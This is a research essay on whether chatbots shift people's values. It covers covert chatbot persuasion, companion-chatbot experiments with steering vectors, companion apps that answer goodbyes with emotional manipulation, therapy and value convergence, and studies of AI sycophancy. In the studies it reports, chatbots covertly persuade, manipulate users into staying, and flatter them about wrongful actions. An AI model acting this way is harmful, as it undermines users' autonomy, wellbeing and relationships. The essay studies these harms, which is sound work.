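How many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. By the same arithmetic, if a chatbot had one open conversation with a tenth of its users and shifted them by 0.36 SD, the average across all users would shift by 0.036 SD, about as much as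 in the whole covert campaign. A few users would have changed considerably and most not at all, which the average would not show.

### How quickly an argued change fades

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how long the 0.36 SD shift lasted. A side experiment on the same service gives some idea. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a randomly chosen group that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The first group's views moved by 0.168 SD in favour of social media, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD.

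Later surveys followed it further. The table gives shifts in favour of social media, in standard deviations.

| Measure | During the experiment | 3 weeks later | 5 to 8 weeks later | About 9 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five questions | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Less belief that scientists agree social media is harmful | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Less support for banning under-16s | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.00 |

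By the last survey, no effect was statistically significant. The most persistent change was in a belief about what scientists think, while support for a ban on under-16s did not change detectably at any point. The conversations seem to have changed people's factual beliefs more than their policy preferences. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and because the comparison group talked to a balanced chatbot, the results do not show what would have happened without any conversation.

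A longer follow-up also found that the effect faded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argue for positions on British policy. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people they had talked to rated the same positions again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI models' remaining effect is evidence that people had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

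Hackenburg and colleagues also measured charitable giving, which is closer to a value such as care for others. After a chat of about ten minutes with an AI fundraiser, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something unrelated. When the researchers offered them another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect.

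Two weeks is a short follow-up compared with these longer studies. In the experiment with the two versions of GPT-4o, the difference in attachment to rules shrank by about 40% in that time, and the difference in concern for outcomes shrank by about a quarter. Both differences could have kept shrinking afterwards.

### How often do values come up?

The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening because most people rarely talk to a chatbot about politics. In the last week of September 2026, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

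Values can come up without any mention of politics. Someone who asks whether to forgive a brother, or whether to turn down a promotion for a partner, is weighing loyalty against pride or ambition. People probably have such conversations more often with companions and therapy-style chatbots than with an assistant that fixes spreadsheets. They also raise these subjects themselves and may return to them repeatedly, so it would be much easier to reach them with messages that could shift their values.

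This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured how often values come up with companions or counsellors. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which gives the inference some indirect support. Even rare conversations can add up. The same researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs about reality.

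More exposure to a chatbot's advice would not necessarily change people's values more. People may have firmer views about their own families than about basic income, and they can check the advice against what happens at home. But they may give more weight to a chatbot they have confided in for a year than to one they met in a survey. Rahman and colleagues leave open whether a brief shift towards personal values would weaken as people got used to the chatbot, or recur and accumulate with regular use.

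## Do AI companions change what people want from other people?

Suppose Dana, who now works alone at home, starts talking to a chatbot most evenings. Three months later she looks forward to it, rings her sister less often and gets irritated when her sister takes two days to reply. She has developed a preference for the chatbot's company, but she may still want her sister's company as much as ever, and her irritation may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Her values would have changed only if friendship and loyalty had come to matter less to her in general, including with people who reply at once.

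Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 4% did so daily. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used products made for companionship.

### How a companion might change people

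People can become attached to those they look after, as well as to those who look after them. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that an AI companion can draw on this wish to care for others, so that users become attached because they believe it needs them. He calls this caregiving system capture. *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026), from the Irish online-safety education service Children of the Digital Age, compares it to the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that children in the 1990s checked constantly although it could do very little. If De Freitas is right, we would expect users to feel sad or guilty about leaving, especially when a chatbot writes that it will be lonely.

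Kirk and colleagues propose a different process, drawn from research on addiction. People usually want what they like, but they can want something as much, or more, while liking it less. A smoker, for example, may enjoy cigarettes less each year but crave them as much as ever. If AI companions have the same effect, people will rate their chats as less enjoyable over time but become more eager to continue them.

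A simpler idea is displacement, meaning that time spent with a chatbot is time not spent with someone else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) lists several researchers who have raised this concern, including Sherry Turkle, who has studied digital companions since the 2000s. Displacement would reduce contact with people. It could also change what they value, because friendships are hard to rebuild once they lapse, and Schwartz argues that people tend to care less about things that have become hard to get.

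Finally, a companion might change the standards by which people judge each other. A chatbot replies within seconds at any hour, rarely disagrees and never needs help. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) mentions unrealistic expectations among the harms that earlier researchers feared. Guingrich and Graziano theorize that when people see an AI system as having humanlike experiences, they think about it as they think about people, so what they get used to with the chatbot carries over to their relationships with people. The theory predicts the strongest effects in users who find the chatbot most humanlike, but it doesn't predict whether those effects will be good or bad, so Dana might lose patience with her sister or get better at telling her what is wrong.

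Attachment and fading enjoyment could both make someone want a chatbot more without changing what they want from people. Researchers have done much less to test displacement and new standards, the mechanisms that directly concern other people.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They define a relationship-seeking chatbot as one that uses humour, simulates emotion, claims lived experience, reveals more about itself over time and expresses a personal interest in the user.

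The researchers changed the model's internal workings instead of instructing it to be warm, because users can often undo instructions by asking for a different tone. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to traits such as warmth. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents relationship-seeking, and added it to or subtracted it from the numbers inside Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. This gave five versions, with doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Here, "warm" means the two versions with a positive dose, and "cold" means the two with a negative dose.

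In the main experiment, 1,996 of the 2,028 adults talked at least once with a randomly assigned version of the chatbot. The experiment also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They were supposed to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of them reached the final session. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

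The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions in the four-week experiment, on scales from 0 to 100. All differences except for helpfulness are statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
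| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Relying on it, or wishing to between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. They found the warm versions slightly less engaging with each session and the cold ones slightly more. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern, so people were probably not just getting tired of filling in scales. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single answers, so they may be measuring the appeal of warmth when it is highest.

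By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Over the same month, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it also fell faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted the AI no longer matched how much they liked it, and that they were growing attached to something that gave them less and less.

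The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They might have felt the same at the end of an evening class, and they were also about to finish a month of easy paid work. Those explanations would apply equally to the cold versions of the chatbot, so they don't explain why sadness rose faster with the warm ones, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

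The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and sadness had risen or fallen. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. But liking fell for 41% of people and sadness rose for 68%, so 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share was lower, which means liking and sadness tended to move together. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. When the researchers compared warm chats about personal matters with cold chats about policy, the figure was one in 11.

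### Wanting more AI company

The result closest to a preference shift is the increase in how likely people thought they were to seek AI company in future. Participants rated this before and after the month, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". The warm versions raised ratings by 5.8 points relative to the cold ones, adjusting for starting ratings. Talking about personal matters rather than policy raised them by 7.5 points, so the subject mattered at least as much as the chatbot's manner. In the other experiment, a single session with a warm version had no detectable effect a month later.

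This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can change whether people *say* they will want AI company. It is weaker evidence of how much a warm chatbot increases that desire, because the study compared it with a deliberately cold one, which may have put people off. People also answered at the end of the four weeks, so the increase may have faded after they stopped using the chatbot. We can't infer much from a stated plan to seek AI company about whether someone will also see friends.

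To measure behavior as well as stated plans, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9).

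Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, and the average difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse about it afterwards (15.8%, against 2.0% to 3.5% for the others). The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, and politeness may explain some of the goodbyes in both.

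### Moderate warmth, and the direction of the market

The version with a warmth dose of +0.5 was the most engaging, produced the most attachment and led to the strongest plans to seek AI company. People liked the warmest version less, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human.

They then measured where commercial models fall on this scale. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, between the unmodified Llama model and the version with the strongest effects. If the trend has continued, newer models may be closer to that version or past it. The scores are based on a single reply to each prompt,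 so they don't show how a model behaves with someone it has talked to for months.

The steering vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. In the researchers' checks, sycophancy rose steadily from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than they used with participants. People may therefore have become attached to the chatbot because it agreed with them rather than because it seemed to care. This matters for the idea of new standards, because a person who gets used to agreement could find an honest friend harder to tolerate.

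Whether the chatbot had a memory made little difference to most results. Even when it had none, people rated the warm versions 13 points higher on how well they remembered them.

### Changed beliefs about AI

The largest effect in the table is on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool. On average, people still leaned towards seeing it as a tool, but those with a warm version leaned that way by 14.5 points less. This difference was present after the first week and stayed about the same.

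Their views of AI in general also changed. Relative to the cold versions, a month with a warm one raised ratings of how conscious AI assistants *seem* by 11 points, and belief that they really are conscious and can feel pleasure or pain by 4.9 points. Most participants still didn't believe that they are conscious or can feel. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief, so changing it seems to take repeated contact.

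These changes in belief could change people's choices without changing their values. If Dana has always cared about others' suffering and comes to think her chatbot can suffer, she may feel she ought to keep it company. Caregiving system capture would work in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the people whose beliefs changed were also the ones who became attached.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

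Some commercial companions pressure users to stay. In a 2025 working paper, De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to end a conversation. Across five general companion apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one form of emotional manipulation. Children of the Digital Age gives the results for each app and for Flourish, a wellness chatbot.

| App | Share of replies to a goodbye that were manipulative |
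|---|---|
| Flourish | 0% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |

A chatbot might, for example, appeal to guilt ("You're leaving already?") or hint that it has something important to say before the user leaves. The researchers also ran experiments with 3,458 American adults, in which manipulative replies led people to send up to 16 times as many further messages as an ordinary goodbye did. Typical effects were smaller.

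The apps vary widely, which suggests that companies can avoid such replies. The results date from 2025, and the apps may have changed since. The results also measure behaviour in the minutes after a goodbye, not a lasting wish for the chatbot's company. A person may stay out of politeness or curiosity, or to complain. A companion that kept someone talking every evening could still take up time they had meant for someone else, whether or not they enjoyed it.

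### Loneliness and time with other people

Companies and researchers often defend companions as a remedy for loneliness, and some evidence supports them. Kirk and colleagues cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), another paper by De Freitas and colleagues, as evidence of this benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' own experiment, people felt a little better (2.5 points) straight after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, but the advantage shrank over the month.

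The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' mental or social health by the end. The difference from the cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and 0.04 SD for social health (loneliness and contact with family and friends). These estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD. They don't rule out a benefit from having a chatbot to talk to at all, since both groups had one.

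People who discussed personal matters with an AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 SD). The policy group did better than people who had only a single session, while the personal group did no better or worse. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused direct harm, though the comparison with the single-session group was not randomized.

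Heavy users look worse off in some other research. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, socialised less with people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, after the researchers accounted for where people started on each measure.

Participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't prove displacement. Suppose 100 people begin the month equally lonely, with a score of 2.0 on a four-point scale. In the second week, ten of them go through a break-up, so their loneliness rises to 3.0 and they start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day instead of five. By the end, the heavy users are one point lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this gap, because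 everyone started with the same score. Even if the chatbot had helped the ten people, they could still end the month lonelier than the rest.

Fang and colleagues did randomise whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and whether they talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Differences between these groups were small. People using either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but the benefit disappeared with longer use. Even these differences are uncertain, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the assigned format had changed. People talked for 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. People who talk for ten minutes by text may differ from those who do so by voice, so comparing people with equal use can bring back the self-selection that random assignment had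 removed.

Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. That would fit the idea that a chatbot partly replaces human company, but every participant used one, so there was no group without a chatbot for comparison. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the chatbot Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships. But with roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

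Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social connection at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives. The carry-over theory predicts this pattern. But the researchers did not randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people who are impressed by it may be more likely to report effects of any kind. The measure also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so someone who said Replika had greatly improved her marriage would score the same as someone who said it had greatly damaged hers.

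None of the three experiments is a strong test of displacement. Five or ten minutes a day is too little to crowd out many friendships, and someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night might respond very differently. Experimenters could hardly assign people to do that for a year, but they could pay heavy users to cut down, as researchers have paid people to leave Facebook.

### Wants, wellbeing and values

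The three experiments measured different parts of what reports on companions often treat as one subject: loneliness, dependence and a changed attitude to other people.

| Experiment | Wants | Wellbeing and social life |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Plans to seek AI company; sadness when the chats end | Depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness, social connectedness |
| Fang and colleagues | Feeling a need for the chatbot; distress when apart from it | Loneliness, socialising with people |
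| Guingrich and Graziano | Wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now" | Loneliness, social health, perceived effects on relationships |

Kirk et al. and Fang et al. measured how much people wanted the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano came closer to measuring whether people still want each other by asking about the wish for company, although "company" could include a chatbot's. They asked these questions four times during the experiment, but used the first day's answers to predict who would find the chatbot humanlike. None of their seven preregistered hypotheses was about whether chatting changed the wish for company.

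None of these experiments reported scores from a general values questionnaire such as Schwartz's, or measured patience with a friend who is slow to reply or disagrees. Companions could plausibly raise people's standards for each other, but these experiments provide no direct evidence either way. A drop in loneliness would not settle the question. Dana could feel less lonely because the chatbot gave her the confidence to see friends, or because she no longer minded not seeing them.

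Each week, participants in the four-week experiment also discussed moral dilemmas with their chatbot, and in another task they discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues kept those results for a separate paper. The results could show whether a warm chatbot influences people's moral judgements or generosity more than a cold one, but a later follow-up would be needed to show whether any change lasted.

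### Children and adolescents

All three experiments recruited adults, whose values change slowly. Younger people's values are still forming, and many of them already use chatbots. In August and September 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, the figure for adults was 64%, and 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily.

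Only 9% of the children who used chatbots said they did so for company or to have someone to talk to, compared with 53% for schoolwork. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media report that put the use of AI companions among teenagers in the United States at around 70%. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. A teenager who tries a companion app once for fun counts as having used one, but she may not say that she uses chatbots for company. A boy who asks a homework chatbot why his friends are ignoring him may not think of that as company either.

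Alongside the survey, Ofcom published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on AI companions and online safety. One risk it discusses is harm from how a relationship with a chatbot develops, even if no single message is harmful. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it recorded what children said they did at one point in time.

An earlier British survey of 1,000 children asked more directly about preferences. Internet Matters' *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025) reports that 15% of children who had used chatbots would rather talk to one than to a real person, and 35% said it was like talking to a friend (Internet Matters, *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go-to for millions of children*). Few surveys compare what children want from chatbots with what they want from people. But the children who preferred chatbots may have found people difficult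 long before they tried one, and the survey had no earlier answers to compare.

A Swedish experiment observed children's choices instead of asking about them. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two co-authors gave 21 questions to children aged six and eight, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. For each question, the child could ask either a parent, who was waiting by the phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which answered aloud on a tablet. For questions about understanding other people, the children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026).

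Choosing a source of answers is different from choosing company. The children may have found a talking tablet more exciting than a phone call to the next room, or thought they could always ask a parent later. If they regularly made the same choice at home, their parents would have fewer chances to explain their own views on how people should treat each other. The experiment did not test whether that happens, or whether ChatGPT's answers changed how the children treated other people.

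## What do therapy-style chatbots teach people to value?

People usually go to therapy to feel better, but therapy can also change what they care about. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether clients discover new priorities for themselves or adopt their therapist's. The same question now applies to therapy-style chatbots.

Suppose Dana misses her sister's birthday dinner because she is packing orders for her shop, and her sister stops speaking to her. A therapist might ask Dana what she wants from the relationship. A chatbot might tell her that she was right to put her business first. Either response could influence how much weight she gives her sister and her shop, even though neither mentions values.

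### Do clients take on their therapist's values?

In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal published a study of 12 patients who answered questions about moral matters, such as sex, aggression and authority, before and after therapy. Those who improved had moved towards their therapist's answers, while those who did not improve tended to move away from them. This pattern became known as value convergence. The psychologist Alan Tjeltveit later proposed the term "value conversion", because mainly the client's values change.

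Larry Beutler reviewed the later research and found that in many studies clients' values moved closer to their therapists', often as the clients improved. But in a 1990 review, Timothy Kelly found that this link with improvement appeared mainly when therapists rated their own clients. Therapists may well judge clients to be healthier when those clients have come to share their views.

Recovery alone could also look like convergence. Suppose most people, including therapists, rate the importance of friendship at 6 out of 7, and a depressed man rates it at 3. If he recovers and goes back to 6, he will have moved towards his therapist's answer even if the therapist had no influence on his rating. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that clients' values move closer to those of their own therapist than to those of other therapists.

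It is unclear whether treatment works better when therapist and client share values. According to *Values in Psychotherapy*, good outcomes are associated with values that are similar but not identical. Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023) cite one study in which similarity predicted good outcomes and another in which it made no significant difference. *The Role of Values and Personality in Therapeutic Alliance* analysed 75 pairs of depressed patients and their therapists, and found no support for the idea that similar values reduce depression by improving the working relationship.

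There is reasonable evidence that some clients end up closer to their therapist's values, but much weaker evidence that the therapist caused the change.

Tjeltveit's ethical objection applies even if therapists influence clients' values only sometimes. Someone who seeks help for panic attacks has agreed to treatment for panic, not to new views on marriage or religion, and therapists have no special expertise in either. Such influence reduces the client's freedom, especially if neither person notices it. In *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, Tjeltveit (1999) argues that therapists need ethical theory to deal with such problems, including the question of who should decide what therapy is for.

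In an earlier Chilean survey cited by Bascuñán and colleagues, 65% of 141 therapists and 68% of 120 clients thought that a therapist's personal values affect the therapy. In the interviews, a few people described therapy as value-free. Only one of them was a therapist, and the rest were clients, who would be the ones affected by any hidden influence.

### Rogers's answer

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, thought that therapy could change people's values without giving them the therapist's. In *Toward a Modern Approach to Values*, Rogers (1964) argued that adults have taken most of their values from parents, church, school and friends to keep their love or approval. In one of his examples, a boy senses that his parents love him more when he thinks of becoming a doctor. He comes to want this above all, but keeps failing chemistry at college. In therapy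 he realises that he likes neither chemistry nor the idea of being a doctor. On Rogers's account, he has learned to trust his own experience again and has not adopted anyone else's values.

The method depends on the therapist steering very little. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to avoid advice, persuasion, interpretation and even reassurance, and to show that they understand and accept the client's feelings. This acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval", so a counsellor could accept that Dana is furious with her sister without agreeing that her sister deserves it.

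Rogers reported that clients of very different therapists, in the United States, the Netherlands, France and Japan, tended to change in similar ways. They came to care less about keeping up appearances and pleasing others, and more about directing their own lives, being open to experience and having close relationships. He took this as a sign that the new values came from the clients themselves.

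But the pattern may have another explanation. Much of it is a move from what Schwartz calls conformity to what he calls self-direction, and a therapist who admired Rogers would hope to see that move. Rogers relied mainly on his own clinical experience and called his propositions tentative.

Even a therapist who gives no advice can encourage some remarks more than others. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Carl Rogers's successful cases. Rogers had responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of remark than to others, and over time the client made most of the favoured kinds more often. This was a single case, but it suggests how a client could pick up a therapist's values even if the therapist never argues for them.

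### From therapists to software

Also in 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a Rogerian therapist by turning people's statements into questions. Modern chatbots can do this too, but they also readily give advice, interpretation and reassurance. Even a chatbot with a neutral manner could influence what people value. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots instructed not to recommend anything still briefly shifted people towards personal values.

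Several conditions that give therapists influence also exist with chatbots. People confide in both. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Users may also trust a chatbot because they see it as impartial, much as some of the Chilean clients saw therapy as value-free.

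Chatbots also allow more repetition, since a client might see a therapist for an hour a week but can talk to a chatbot every night. The review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes values as changing lastingly when a new way of thinking becomes connected to a person's existing ones and starts to affect everyday perceptions and behaviour. Frequent conversations about the same problem give this more chances to happen.

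Therapy also gives people words for their troubles. Dana could describe her sister's silence as hurt, or she could learn from a chatbot to call it manipulation. Dana may owe a hurt sister an apology, but she may feel entitled to keep her distance from a manipulative one. The new word first changes what Dana believes about her sister. It could also change her values if she began to see ordinary demands from friends and relatives as manipulation and came to care less about meeting them. None of the experiments discussed here tested this.

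The choice of treatment goals may matter more, because someone has to decide what counts as getting better. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values for Mental Health Integration*, a study of language models' own values, points out that human therapists' values influence how they assess a client, which goals they set and what they regard as change. Research on which values go with good mental health does not settle which goals to choose. People who value openness often have less depression, but many such links vary between countries. For example, people who gave power a high priority tended to worry more in a Nepali sample but not in a German one. A chatbot that treated independence from one's family as a sign of health everywhere would be making a value judgment.

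Other parts of therapy have no equivalent in most chatbots. A trainee therapist discusses cases with a supervisor, who may notice that the trainee's clients all seem to leave their partners. Therapy usually ends, and the client then has to live by any new priorities without the therapist's encouragement. A therapist also has a reputation and a licence to lose, and a friend who gives Dana bad advice about her sister may have to spend time with them both afterwards.

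Chatbots could also reverse the direction of influence seen in therapy. In the studies of convergence, clients' values moved toward their therapists' values, which largely stayed the same. A sycophantic chatbot instead adjusts its answers to what the user seems to believe. Dana would then be more likely to become surer of the view she arrived with, even one she formed on a bad evening, than to take on the chatbot's values.

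### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured this tendency in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Their measure was the share of clear verdicts on a user's action that endorsed it. They tested three collections of messages:

| Messages | Number | Models' endorsement compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% higher than people, who endorsed 39% of actions |
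| Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51%, against 0% for people |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% |

The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the three separate differences (48, 51 and 47) average about 49, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where people affirmed 0% of actions. On this reading, the models affirmed about 87% of actions in the general requests, compared with 39% for people. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only 58%.

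The 0% also needs some care, because the researchers chose posts where readers had condemned the writer. A model could disagree with those readers only by siding with the writer, so even random errors would have made it look too agreeable. The general requests are a fairer comparison, because people endorsed some of the actions in them and not others. The human answers to these requests came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues (2025). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

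Flattery can be hard to spot. Stanford (2026) found that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. A model replied that it seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

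Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit, then read a reply that either took their side or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to affirm the user's actions or to disapprove of them. The affirming version affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

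Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, taking steps to improve things or changing their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who got the flattering advice and those who got the critical advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
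|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already knew the other person and had their own view of what happened. Even so, a one-point change on a seven-point scale is large for one short conversation about their own lives.

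Participants also wrote messages to the other person. About 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, but participants wrote the messages as part of the study, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

The flattering replies may have had these effects because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Dana's chatbot never asks how the evening looked to her sister, Dana may not think about it. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, because they did not vary only how much the replies said about the other person.

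A warm, humanlike reply had no more effect on people's judgements than a machine-like one, so agreement seems to matter more than friendliness when people judge a quarrel. The two were harder to separate in Kirk and colleagues' companion experiment, where making a chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. Participants rated advice as better and more trustworthy if they thought a person had written it, but flattery affected them just as much when they thought the advice came from AI. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

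People rated the advice that took their side about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted its source more. In two of the experiments, including the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return for similar questions. This strengthens the case that companies have an incentive to keep the flattery, although people were only stating their intentions after a single conversation.

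The design's main weakness is that it had no neutral group. The figures for the live chat imply average ratings of about 4.2 after critical advice and 5.2 after flattering advice. Without a chatbot, people might have given 4.2, in which case flattery caused the whole difference, or 5.2, in which case the critical chatbot caused it by making people doubt themselves. The researchers considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. They could still have included a group who only thought about the conflict or talked it over with a friend.

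### The exchange in *Science*

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a July 2026 letter in the same journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the randomised experiments had established a causal effect of flattery. But the letter's main objection, excerpted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), was that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble the way people respond to each other in everyday life, where they also flatter their friends. Meng also warned that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

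Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison for a chatbot's level of agreement depends on its role. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The researchers had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the user's conflict, because users often see AI as neutral and objective. The results also held when they used judgements from paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would agree with a user more or less than strangers do.

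The objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people in general do, since a friend might have told Dana that her sister was overreacting. The objection matters much less for the three experiments, which compared flattering advice with critical advice and did not depend on how often real people flatter each other. A friend is arguably the wrong comparison for therapy-style chatbots anyway, because a counsellor who followed Rogers would avoid both approval and blame.

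### Why this is not yet a change in values

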